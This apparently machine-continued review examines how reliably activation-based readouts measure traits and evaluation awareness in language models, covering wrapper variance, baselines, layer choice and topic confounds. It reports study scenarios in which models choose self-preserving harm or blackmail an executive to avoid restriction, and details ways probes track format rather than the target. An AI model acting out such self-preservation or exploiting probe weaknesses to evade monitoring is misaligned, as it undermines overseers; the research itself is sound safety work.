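$$E\rho^2(k,n) = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mw}/k + \sigma^2_{mi}/n + \sigma^2_{e}/(kn)}$$

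A stricter coefficient, Φ, measures how well the design estimates a model's absolute level. It also counts effects such as w and i as error, because a lenient wrapper would raise a model's level even if it raised every model's level by the same amount.

With one wrapper and one block of items, Noël found a reliability of 0.018 for the four Qwen2.5 models, and a Φ of 0.014. The wrapper-by-model component was 13.4 times the item-by-model component. Taking the variance between models as 1, the published coefficients imply values of roughly 46 and 3.4 for these two components. With one wrapper and unlimited items, the last two terms in the denominator vanish:

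$$E\rho^2(1,\infty) \approx \frac{1}{1 + 46} \approx 0.021$$

With unlimited wrappers and the four blocks of items that Noël used, only the item-by-model term remains:

$$E\rho^2(\infty,4) \approx \frac{1}{1 + 3.4/4} \approx 0.54$$

Researchers will therefore gain a lot from writing more wrappers but almost nothing from collecting more test items. The wrappers need to be independent, though. Noël's 36 pairs come from only twelve framings, and analysing them as 36 separate draws raised the calculated reliability of the whole design from 0.257 to 0.629.

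The model accounted for 0.8% of the total variance in scores. This is less than the reliability of 0.018 because the total also includes differences between wrappers and between items that don't affect the ranking.

The share may be small because the four sizes of the model are alike in evaluation awareness, rather than because the instrument is bad. Even a good thermometer would give a low reliability if all the patients had the same temperature. After averaging over wrappers, the models' scores differed by only 0.023, compared with 0.102 in Manek's results for the same models. If the real differences were as large as Manek's, about nine wrappers would be enough to reach the conventional reliability target of 0.80.

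Adding a fourth family, SmolLM2, raised Noël's reliability for comparing families with one wrapper from 0.00002 to 0.640, which shows how much the mix of models matters. All the SmolLM2 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the comparison between families had partly become a comparison between sizes. Noël seems right not to have reported the higher figure as an improvement.

The problem also appears when models are questioned directly. Hung asked models how they felt about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or repetitive work, using five kinds of question. A model's ranking of the outcomes, averaged over all five kinds, had a reliability of 0.348, which implies a reliability of about 0.10 for a single kind. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 kinds. The five kinds differed more than rewordings of one question would, since some asked for a choice between two outcomes and others for a rate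 of exchange.

### Choices that papers leave out

Two researchers who use the same wrapper may still compute different scores. Noël wrote twelve versions of the published procedure, all consistent with its description. They differed in details such as which layers to include, whether to drop blank tokens and the special token at the start of a prompt, and whether to shorten long prompts. When the analysis included these versions as another facet, they accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. During the project, a change in a file's line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

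Chaudhary and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-OSS-20B. They tried three chat templates (the markup that marks where each turn begins and ends), and the default template gave a much higher peak score than the other two.

The 27.5% share depends on which variants the analyst includes. This problem is much easier to solve than the one with wrappers, because researchers can publish their code and use the same pipeline for every model. In Noël's data, reliability was 0.526 with the pipeline fixed and 0.041 when the result had to hold across pipelines.

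### What a direction without content can score

Nguyen and colleagues compared their direction, which had an AUROC of 0.816, with simpler explanations. Prompt length gave an AUROC of 0.584, the number of special characters gave 0.598 and random directions gave 0.517. They concluded that the direction had picked up meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than a spurious correlation.

Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a prompt but ignores their order, and it separated the same 400 prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Length alone gave 0.595, in line with the earlier result. The test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are real requests, so the word "choices" identifies one group and "write" the other. The classifier learned from labelled examples of these groups and the directions did not, so comparing 0.993 with 0.816 would be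 unfair. But the result means that a direction can do well on this set by tracking format alone.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, showed that a readout can reflect the format of the prompt. She trained a classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to tell benchmark questions from user requests. When a language model rewrote user requests in benchmark format, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as evaluations. Training on all four combinations of format and purpose cut this to 7.2%. The drop is encouraging, but the new training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the sources.

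Other results suggest that activations carry information beyond the prompt's format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked open models to say whether prompts came from tests. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.491 when format no longer revealed the answer. But probes on activations kept an AUROC above 0.98 after rewrites that pushed the models' own answers below chance. The probes detect something that survives rewording, though a high AUROC can't show what it is.

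The next step is to find out what a direction would score if it contained nothing about evaluation. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for this purpose: train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does. Noël adapted the idea to the difference of means. For each pair of contrasting prompts, a coin toss decides which one counts as the evaluation:

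$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two sides of pair i. If every sᵢ is +1, the formula gives the real direction. Random signs give a content-free direction from the same prompts, processed the same way.

Such a direction can still score well above zero. The prompts differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction reached an average AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer, and choosing the best layer raises the score further. Nguyen and colleagues tested their random directions only at the layer where the real direction did best, so the random directions did not benefit from that choice.

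Noël applied the new baseline to Manek's published scores for four Qwen2.5 models, placing the prompt in either the system message or the user's message. Content-free directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. One model's score was at least two standard deviations above its baseline with the prompt in the system message, and two others' were with it in the user's message, but none were in both cases. The 7B model's published score of 0.190 was below both of its baselines, 0.220 and 0.203.

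Those two baselines correspond to an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.72. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in six other models and concludes that all six distinguish evaluation from deployment internally. The baseline for its prompts may well be lower, but the AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing that baseline.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't make the score valid either. It made differences between models more reliable in Noël's data, but two of the four Qwen2.5 models then scored below zero on average, which means they did worse than an arbitrary direction. A score that is consistently below zero is reliable, but it is unlikely to measure evaluation awareness.

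A second concept, refusal of harmful requests, gave similar results. Real directions clearly beat the baseline in only three of eleven combinations of model and concept. The evidence from refusal is weaker because both real and content-free directions came close to perfect separation, which left little room for a difference between them.

The scrambled-label test by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, described earlier, concerned steering. It does not show how well the scrambled directions would separate texts, which is the comparison needed to judge a readout.

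### Which published claims survive

Chaudhary and colleagues found that scores rise with model size, and this held in the check that Noël could run. When Noël subtracted the part of each score that comes from choosing the best layer, the correlation with size fell from 0.600 to 0.561. The scrambled-label baseline would be a harder test, but it would require running all 15 models again, some with 70 billion parameters. Two of the released data files that Noël examined also seem to have their layers and items swapped. This is unresolved, and the sign of one published relationship depends on which arrangement is correct.

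Manek's main claim, about where the signal is strongest, has weaker support. In Qwen2.5, the best layer was near the end of the 1.5B and 3B models but near the start of the 14B and 32B models. Noël found that AUROC barely changes across the best layers, so a different sample of items can easily change which layer scores highest. Resampling moved the best layer across 26% of the model's depth in the median case, and up to 83%. The shift Manek reported is larger than the median uncertainty and may be real, but a single best layer per model can't establish it. Trait studies that choose the highest-scoring layer take a similar risk.

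Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis because its small models scored unusually high, and they suspected that the family's training data included the test material. If so, the small models should score high with any wrapper. In Noël's design, they scored higher than the large models with 18 of the 36 wrappers, so the high scores in the original study could come from contamination or from the wrapper's wording.

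Noël also attributes the conflict over size to the choice of wrapper, since both published correlations lie within the range from −0.988 to +0.939. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because almost any correlation would lie within that range. More importantly, both studies appear to describe the same set of 203 contrasting items, made for the method of Nguyen and colleagues. If they used the same wording, differences in models or processing must explain the conflict.

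### How much of this applies to traits

The main variance estimates come from only four models, which leaves three degrees of freedom, and they changed considerably in the repeats. The model's share of the variance was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, with single-wrapper reliabilities of 0.067 and 0.263. The wrapper-by-model component was larger than the model component every time. It seems safe to conclude that one wrapper is too few for comparing models, but not that the model accounts for less than 1% of a typical score.

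Noël's wrappers are also not a random sample of what researchers would write. More similar framings would have produced smaller differences, and some concepts may be less sensitive to wording. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares directions meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful to what determined its answer. Directions for different cues, reconstructed at the same middle layer, had average cosines between 0.71 and 0.88 in three models, about twice Noël's 0.37.

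Trait pipelines are also partly protected already, because they usually read the model's replies instead of the prompt and average over several wrappers. *The Assistant Axis* used five pairs of system prompts for each of 240 traits, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues used five for each of theirs. Five wrappers are better than one, but with the Qwen2.5 components, reliability would be only 1 / (1 + 46/5), or about 0.10, even with unlimited items. No study discussed here has repeated the full design with character traits, several models and crossed wrappers, so it is unknown whether traits have components close to these.

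The closest test of this view is in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, attitudes and risky behaviours with Llama 2 7B. For each set, the researcher built directions with seven types of prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between directions for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of this spread arose because some prompts included the answer letter while others stopped just before it, and the model performs different computations at those two points.

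Even among prompts that stopped before the answer, the cosines were only 0.32 to 0.44. Yet for two of these prompt types, ten pairs of examples were enough to reproduce the full direction with a cosine above 0.9. Noël found the same pattern for evaluation awareness, where directions barely depend on the sample of items but change a great deal with the prompt.

The different directions had similar effects when used for steering. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt were generally easy to steer with the others, and many correlations were above 0.8. Agreement was much weaker for individual questions, and sometimes negative. This is a concern for an auditor scoring a single reply, although the experiment measured changes in the model's answers, not projections.

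Geng and colleagues provide evidence more favourable to trait readouts. When they compared a trait's direction from one pair of characters with the average of its directions from four other pairs, the median correlation was 0.747. The wording around the characters' names stayed the same, so this was a milder test than Noël's. Changing the type of prompt affected which traits they could measure. Prompts that named only the trait produced too few usable replies for the harmful side of 18 out of 54 morally loaded traits, while prompts that named both a character and the trait produced enough for all 54.

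Many audits don't need to compare different models. They ask whether one model has changed, for example after further training, and wrapper effects may matter less there. With the same wrapper and items, the difference between two versions of a model is:

$$X_1 - X_2 = (m_1 - m_2) + \big[(mw)_1 - (mw)_2\big] + \big[(mi)_1 - (mi)_2\big] + (e_1 - e_2)$$

If both versions respond to the wrapper in nearly the same way, the wrapper terms cancel, however large they are. There is no particular reason to expect two unrelated models to respond alike, so their wrapper terms remain.

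This is a good argument for keeping the prompts fixed, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did for all their checkpoints, but it still assumes that the terms cancel. Noël compared models of different sizes, not versions of one model, so the study doesn't show how well they cancel between versions. Training can also change how a model responds to an instruction to be sycophantic without changing how sycophantic it is by default. If the analyst rebuilds the direction for each version, that change alone could move the score. Keeping the old direction avoids this, but it may no longer fit the new model. The mismatch can be large over most of pretraining, as the low cosine between the earliest and final trait directions showed, but a short round of further training would probably cause less of it. Scoring both versions with several wrappers would show whether the score rises or falls consistently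 across them.

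## How much the choice of layer and token position matters

Even after fixing the prompts, an analyst has thousands of activations to choose from. For Qwen2.5-7B, the analyst can compute a sycophancy direction at each of the 28 layers and use it to score the last token of the prompt, the average activation over the reply, or any other stretch of text. Researchers make these choices in different ways, and a direction that works well at one layer may do almost nothing at another.

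The same layer number also falls at different relative depths in different models. Layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but a quarter of the way through Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses layer 0 for the token's starting vector, before any layer has run, while other researchers use it for the first layer. This means that "layer 20" in one paper can be one layer off from "layer 20" in another, even for the same model.

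### Rules for choosing a layer

One rule, which requires only labelled texts, is to choose the layer that most separates texts that show the trait from texts that don't. But any difference between the two groups can add to the separation, so the chosen layer may be the one where formality or topic differs most between them.

A second rule, which Lambert says is the usual one, is to choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect. This at least ties the choice to the model's behavior, but a strong effect can be useless. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B seemed highly steerable only because steering in one direction broke the model's answers.

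A third rule is to choose the layer that best predicts a target. Karny and colleagues used this rule to choose layer 20 of Llama 3.2 3B, and their target was the trait level requested in each prompt. For an audit, a rating of the replies would be a better target.

The last rule is to copy a layer from earlier work. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) took layer 20 from the original persona-vector paper and used it in three other models. Copying keeps analysts from picking whichever layer gives the most favorable result, but the best layer may be different in the new model.

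### The case for layer 20

Layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B has the best record of any single choice. Sun and Zhang used it for altruism, and Geng and colleagues used it for their 385 traits. They repeated their comparison with human ratings at other layers, and the match was closest at layer 20 whether the prompt named a trait, a character or both. They note that the original paper had identified the same layer for other traits.

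Picking the best of 28 layers can explain almost none of this match, because the correlation at layer 20 was 0.765, while shuffling the traits gave correlations with a standard deviation of only 0.0037. The match is also good evidence because it uses a human standard, whereas the separation rule only measures how well the model's activations distinguish two sets of texts. However, the match was well above chance at every layer tested, so layer 20 is the best of many that work. An average over hundreds of traits can also hide individual traits that peak at other layers.

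Three papers that use layer 20 are weaker evidence for that choice than three independent findings would be, because researchers who follow the same recipe on the same model tend to reuse the recipe's layer.

Lu and colleagues did check the layer they copied. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system faces a threat such as shutdown and can save itself by causing harm. They then built a direction for self-preservation and found that projections were higher when a model chose the harmful option. To compare layers, they took the centres of four groups of replies and added up the distances between them:

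| Layer | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 5.59 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 7.48 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 15.70 | 3.02 | 2.30 |

The distance grows from each listed layer to the next, and layer 20 is the last one listed, so these figures can't show that the distance peaks there. Lu and colleagues still take them as support for layer 20. They calculated projections at every layer but tabulated only these five. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and the other two models have 32, so the distance may keep growing well beyond layer 20.

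Distance between groups is also a flawed measure for comparing layers, because it depends on the length of the activations. Activations usually get longer from layer to layer, since each layer adds to the running vector. Doubling the length of every activation would double the distances without changing how much the groups overlap. The total distance grows about fifteenfold from layer 4 to layer 20 in all three models, and some of that growth probably reflects length alone. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

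Lu and colleagues also plotted layers 18, 19, 21 and 22, which looked much like layer 20. This suggests that being off by a layer or two matters little. Neighbouring layers should look similar, because each layer adds only a little to the residual stream it receives from the layer before, so their similarity doesn't show that layer 20 is better than layer 12.

### Steering works best in earlier layers

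Liu and colleagues studied 20 patterns of behaviour, including tidiness, financial risk-taking and giving in to pressure. They gave models scenarios with two reasonable options. In one, several bags of groceries are lying around a kitchen, and the model can leave them as they are or sort everything out. The researchers built a direction for each pattern and added it at one layer at a time, with a range of strengths in both directions. They then measured how far the model's choices moved:

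$$S_\ell = \max_{c_- < 0 < c_+} \big[A_\ell(c_+) - A_\ell(c_-)\big]$$

Here A is the share of answers that pick the option the direction points toward, and c is the strength of the push at layer ℓ. If A is 90% with a push one way and 10% with a push the other way, S is 0.8. The maximum covers only ranges of strength in which fewer than 1% of answers were unreadable, which rules out the broken early layers mentioned above.

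In Llama-3.1-8B, the average of S over five of the patterns was between 0.82 and 0.89 at its peak, in layers 8 to 12. It fell below 0.30 after layer 14. All 20 patterns together showed much the same band. The researchers then chose one layer for each of seven models:

| Model | Chosen layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 0.41 |
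| Qwen2.5-14B | 21 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 0.49 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen layer is layer 11, nine layers before the commonly used layer 20. No fixed fraction of the depth would have worked for every model either. The middle layer suits the largest Qwen model but is well past the peak in both Llama models.

Each point in the sweep rests on 20 test scenarios per pattern, so small differences between layers mean little. The sharp drop in late layers may also be partly an artefact, because Liu and colleagues tried the same strengths, from −5 to +5, throughout Llama-3.1-8B. The average activation at layer 8 had a length of about 10. If later activations are longer, the same push changes them proportionally less.

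The drop is unlikely to be only an artefact, since Beckmann and Butlin cite earlier studies in which steering worked best in a narrow band of central layers and had essentially no effect in late ones. They propose that persona directions act as early switches, so steering cannot change the model's way of responding once it is set.

### Whether reading and steering should share a layer

Steering needs enough layers after the intervention to turn it into different words or choices. Reading only requires the activation to contain information about the trait, and what one layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. A late layer could therefore work well for reading a trait even if it works badly for steering.

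The results for Llama-3.1-8B in Lu and colleagues' study are consistent with this pattern. At layer 20, a simple classifier trained on the projections separated harmful from safe choices with an AUROC of 0.782. But steering toward self-preservation at the same layer raised the share of harmful choices only from 3.7% to 4.8% at a strength of 3, and to 7.1% at a strength of 4. Layer 20 is well beyond the band that Liu and colleagues found for this model. However, the model made few harmful choices to begin with, so the weak effect might have other causes.

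Evaluation awareness, which is not a character trait, is a second example. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* followed OLMo-3-7B through several stages of training. After the first round of fine-tuning, the direction and its ability to separate prompts hardly changed (the cosine between later versions of the direction was at least 0.998). But the effect of steering grew with each stage at the best layers, while the results at the worst layers deteriorated.

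Layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B may have been chosen with a steering test. Lambert describes steering strength as the usual basis for choosing a layer, and Lu and colleagues cite the original paper for the claim that persona vectors work best around layer 20. If so, two steering tests on the same model favored different layers, 11 and 20, and the difference is not evidence that analysts should steer at layer 11 and read at layer 20.

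The two tests may have measured different effects. Liu and colleagues counted choices between two options, while the original recipe has a judge model rate how strongly free text shows a trait. Steering at a late layer might still change the tone of a reply when it can no longer change a decision. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, a layer that works well for tone could be a poor choice for auditing conduct.

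Reading and steering can use different layers unless an auditor cites the steering result to support the readout. The directions at layers 11 and 20 are different vectors, so successful steering with one is weak evidence about scores from the other.

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steer each Big Five trait at two layers. To choose the first, they give the model neutral prompts, shift the activations slightly at each layer in turn and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. The most responsive layer becomes the fixed layer for that trait. A quicker version of the test finds the most responsive layer for each new prompt. The fixed layer gets a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2. In their comparison, steering at both layers produced a wider gap between high and low trait scores than steering at either alone.

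Neither test checks whether the change in the output is related to the trait, so a layer that is sensitive to any disturbance would score highest. Steering at two layers may also work better than steering at one no matter how the analyst picks the layers. A comparison with two fixed layers would have shown whether it does.

The hybrid would not work for reading traits in its current form, because if one reply is scored at layer 12 and another at layer 18, the two scores are on different scales. A readout could instead use several fixed layers, standardise the scores at each layer against a reference set of texts, and average them. This avoids choosing a single layer, but averaging won't remove much noise because neighbouring layers make similar errors.

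### The cost of picking the best layer

Searching for the best layer makes even a useless readout look better than chance. Suppose a direction contains no information about the trait, so its true AUROC is 0.5 at every layer. The value measured on a test set will still vary by chance. With n texts in each group, its standard error is about

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{6n}}$$

which is 0.03 for about 185 texts per group. An analyst who picks one layer in advance will get a value between 0.44 and 0.56 about 95% of the time.

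Now suppose the analyst tests all 28 layers and reports the highest value. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 28 draws is on average 2.01 standard errors above the mean:

$$0.5 + 2.01 \times 0.03 \approx 0.56$$

When the best of 28 layers is selected, chance alone typically produces a value at the upper edge of what it allows for a single layer. The chance that at least one layer passes a one-sided test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. Testing three token positions at each layer gives 84 candidates and raises the best chance value only slightly, to an average of about 0.57.

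Real layers don't make independent errors. Since they share most of their content, a text that happens to score too high at layer 19 will probably score too high at layer 20 as well. The 28 values then rise and fall together, and the highest one has less room to stand out. If every pair of layers had the same correlation ρ between their errors, the expected maximum would be

$$0.5 + 2.01 \times 0.03 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

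This gives about 0.54 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.52 for a correlation of 0.9. With perfect correlation, every layer has the same value, so the search doesn't change the average. In practice, neighbouring layers correlate more strongly than distant ones, so no single ρ fits every pair, but the inflation should be smaller than 0.06.

A larger test set reduces the inflation further, and quadrupling the number of texts halves it. The inflation is also smaller when one layer is much better than the rest, because the highest-scoring layer is then usually the best one. When the curve is nearly flat at the top, as Noël found for evaluation awareness, luck mostly determines which layer scores highest. A larger test set doesn't help with the content-free directions described earlier, though, because they separate texts by real differences unrelated to the target.

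Karny and colleagues chose their layer and reported their results on the same prompts. With 25 prompts per trait, a score unrelated to the trait would explain about 4% of the variance by chance. Even at the best of 28 layers, the average over eight traits would be below 10% by chance. The published figures range from 34% to 90%, so layer selection can't have produced them, although it may have raised them a little.

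The safest approach is to choose the layer on one set of texts and report the result on another. Where this isn't possible, the baseline should also be allowed its best layer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* did this when it compared readouts with a judge's ratings of whether the model's output showed awareness of a test. The highest correlation at any layer of any model was about 0.19, but random directions did better than the real direction in four of the six models when they could also use their best layer.

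### Which tokens to read

An activation can only reflect tokens up to its own position, which determines much of what each position can measure.

The last token of the prompt comes after the system prompt and the user's message, so its activation can reflect both. It can also reflect what the model is about to write. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude began the line that ended with that word. A warning before the reply begins is therefore possible in principle.

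But this score can't distinguish between replies to the same prompt. If a model samples ten replies and three are sycophantic, all ten get the same score. This limits how well the score can correlate with ratings of individual replies:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_b}{\sigma^2_b + \sigma^2_w}}$$

Here σ²_b is the variance in ratings between prompts, and σ²_w is the variance among replies to the same prompt. If the two are equal, even a perfect prompt score can't correlate above 0.71 with the ratings of individual replies. This limit is acceptable for learning what a prompt tends to produce, but not for finding the bad replies.

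A trait score read from a single token also depends on which token it is. Karny and colleagues got stable scores only from complete sentences with proper punctuation. This makes sense, because the activation at a full stop differs from the activation at a word for reasons unrelated to the trait. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reduces this problem by reading activations after adding the chat template, which normally ends every prompt with the same marker.

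Karny and colleagues also noticed that shorter prompts gave more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so prompt length seems to matter. They suggest that averaging over more tokens added noise, but they did not test this. That explanation is probably wrong, because their formula uses only the final token and averaging tends to cancel random noise.

The last token can also miss information that other positions contain. For evaluation awareness in Nemotron-49B, a readout from the last token had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers but fell to near chance in all later layers. When the researchers averaged over the prompt's tokens instead, the middle layers separated test questions from real requests. Someone who tried only the last token might have concluded that this model doesn't represent the difference beyond its first few layers.

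The same result shows a weakness in the largest-separation rule. Nemotron is among the six models with an AUROC above 0.7 only because of its earliest layers. The model has done little processing by then, so the readout is more likely to reflect superficial features of the prompt than recognition of being tested.

The prompt average separates the prompts better, but that doesn't necessarily make it more valid. It includes the activation at every token, and benchmark questions use different words from ordinary requests, so wording may explain some of the separation. It also weights early tokens as heavily as later ones, although their activations can't reflect anything that comes after them. If an instruction to flatter the user comes in the last sentence of a long prompt, most of the tokens in the average come before it.

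A score read only from the user's turn can reflect the user's tone and the instructions in the system prompt, but not a change of persona that begins in the model's reply. Two conversations with the same text up to the end of the user's message have identical activations up to that point, even if the replies differ.

The reply average does reflect what the model wrote, which makes it the natural choice for judging individual replies. It comes too late for a warning, and it can hide a short lapse. Because projection is linear, the score of the average is the average of the scores at each token:

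$$\Big\langle \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t,\; v \Big\rangle = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \langle a_t, v \rangle$$

Suppose a 200-token reply contains one flattering sentence of 20 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores 0. Its average is 0.5, the same as for a mildly flattering reply in which every token scores 0.5. An auditor can tell the two apart without running the model again by keeping the token scores or averaging them within each sentence.

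Moving the readout into the reply doesn't guarantee a better match with behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* took the readout at the last token of the reply, after the model had written everything the judge would rate. The correlation with the judge's ratings was no better than for random directions. However, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs were rated zero, so there was very little variation to predict.

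Many studies build a direction at one token position and use it at another. Karny and colleagues build theirs from activations averaged over replies and apply it to the last token of the system prompt. Geng and colleagues also build theirs from replies, but apply it to quotations in the model's input. A constant difference between positions does no harm if every text is read at the same position. A more serious problem is that the direction that best separates replies may not be the one that best separates prompts. This may be one reason Geng and colleagues found only a modest correlation between their scores for quoted dialogue and human ratings, although the change in the kind of text could also explain it.

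Lu and colleagues projected both the last prompt token's activation and the average activation over the reply onto their self-preservation direction. The increase they report for harmful choices is in the reply average. That supports using the score to recognise a harmful choice in a reply, but it doesn't show that the score can predict the choice beforehand.

The part of a response used to build a direction also matters. Liu and colleagues wrote a rationale and an action for each side of every scenario, then built one direction from the rationale tokens and another from the action tokens. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.37. In the grocery scenario, both directions made Llama-3.1-8B leave the bags unsorted. Its stated reason was that this felt "more spontaneous and flexible" under the rationale direction, and that it was "not really in the mood" to unpack under the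 action direction.

Liu and colleagues conclude that directions from rationales capture the intended behaviour more cleanly. But their comparison changes the content of the tokens as well as their position, because they told the model that generated the texts to put the motive in the rationale and only the action in the response. An analyst therefore can't expect the same improvement from averaging activations over a different part of an ordinary reply.

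## Whether a readout tracks the topic instead of the trait

Traits tend to occur with particular topics. Cruel replies mention suffering more often than kind ones do, so a score that responds only to mentions of suffering could appear to measure cruelty on many test sets. That score would also rise when a model summarises a history of torture for a student, even though the summary is not cruel.

### How topic gets into a direction

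Most recipes put the same questions to the model under both wrappers, which keeps the topic of the question out of the direction, but the replies can still differ in topic. One question that Zeng and colleagues wrote for evil is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet containing a lot of cash. An evil reply will probably talk about keeping the money and an ordinary one about returning it, so the direction will include the difference between talk of theft and talk of honesty. The 50 dilemmas that Sun and Zhang used for altruism have the same weakness. Geng and colleagues rejected scenarios that named either end of the trait, but the answers can still contain the trait's vocabulary.

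Topic can affect a score even when the two sets of texts are perfectly balanced, because the model may represent the topic and the trait along similar directions. Klein studies both problems with a simple artificial model. Let T be 1 if a text shows the trait and 0 if not, let N be 1 if the text is about the topic and 0 if not, and let its activation be

$$x = T u + N v + \varepsilon$$

where u and v are directions of length one with cosine c, and ε is noise. Suppose that a share ρ of the trait-showing texts is about the topic, and that the same share of the trait-free texts is not. The difference of means is then

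$$d = u + (2\rho - 1)\,v$$

Changing only the topic shifts the score by ⟨d, v⟩, and changing only the trait shifts it by ⟨d, u⟩. The ratio of the two shifts is

$$\frac{\langle d, v\rangle}{\langle d, u\rangle} = \frac{c + (2\rho - 1)}{1 + (2\rho - 1)\,c}$$

If u and v are at right angles but 90% of the trait-showing texts are about the topic, a change of topic moves the score 0.8 times as far as a change in the trait. Klein's simulations with several kinds of probe gave a ratio of about 0.75. With balanced texts, the ratio equals c, the cosine between u and v, so at a cosine of 0.6 a change of topic moves the score 60% as far as a change in the trait. If topic and trait always coincide, the ratio is 1 and the score can't separate them.

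Balancing the texts therefore removes only the correlation between topic and trait in those texts. If the topic and trait directions overlap, the analyst has to change the trait direction.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe can detect a concept from context alone in a model that classifies images. They trained a probe to detect a concept such as a horse, collected horse-free images that it misclassified as horses, and trained a second probe to detect those images. Although its training data contained no examples of the original concept, the second probe detected that concept with 74% accuracy, averaged over 148 concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may not come from context, because an image misclassified as a horse may show an animal with a similar shape.

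### Text about a trait and text that shows it

A model can report cruelty in a news summary, condemn it, write a cruel villain in a story or be cruel to the user. Auditors mainly want to detect cruelty to the user, but a direction built from cruel and kind replies also captures differences in the replies' topics.

Research on lie detection offers some evidence that probe scores reflect topic as well as trait. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) trained a probe on simple examples and tested it in realistic situations where Llama 3.3 70B deceives. The probe gave far lower scores to ordinary replies unrelated to deception. A pure lie detector should score honest replies low whatever their topic, so this gap suggests that topic may affect the scores. In a blog post of the same title, the researchers suggest that the probe may partly detect text related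 to deception rather than text that is actually deceptive.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for sycophancy, which is a character trait, as well as for bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). When researchers filtered out tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts and written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. A probe that relies on an instruction to flatter the user is detecting mentions of sycophancy, and may miss sycophancy that the text doesn't mention. The drop may overstate the problem, though, because a model's written reasoning can be part of the behaviour.

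In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to keep topic out of their directions, which represented emotions rather than character traits in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 12 stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, so every emotion covered the same topics. The researchers then found the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text and removed them from each emotion's direction.

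The directions still responded to other people's emotions. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that can blackmail an executive to avoid being restricted. The desperation score rose sharply when the model read the executive's plea to keep an affair secret, and it was also high while the model planned the blackmail. The score alone doesn't distinguish the executive's desperation from the model's decision to exploit it.

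Scoring only the tokens that the model writes should help. Sofroniew and colleagues tested eight prompts in which the user's feelings differed from those expected in the reply. Scores in the reply correlated at 0.87 with scores at the marker that opens the reply, and at 0.59 with scores at the end of the user's message. But a reply can also discuss someone else. When a text described two people with different emotions, the score for each person's emotion rose again wherever the text referred to that person.

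The researchers also looked for a direction that tracks a speaker's lasting emotional state, using dialogues in which characters hid an emotion or talked about something else. Their classifier picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, compared with about 7% by chance. In ordinary documents, however, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content, which suggests that the classifier had learned quirks of its training dialogues. These experiments don't show whether character traits work like emotions. If they do, a readout measures whatever trait is relevant to the current passage, not a lasting disposition of the model.

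A readout can apparently measure harmful actions separately from harmful content. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) compares a direction built from pairs of safe and harmful content with one built from pairs of safe and unsafe tool use. In both models tested, the cosine between the two directions was near zero through most layers, whereas directions built from separate halves of the same kind of pair had cosines of 0.81 and 0.87. A readout built from content may therefore miss harmful actions. Differences in format between the two kinds of pair may also have contributed to the low cosine.

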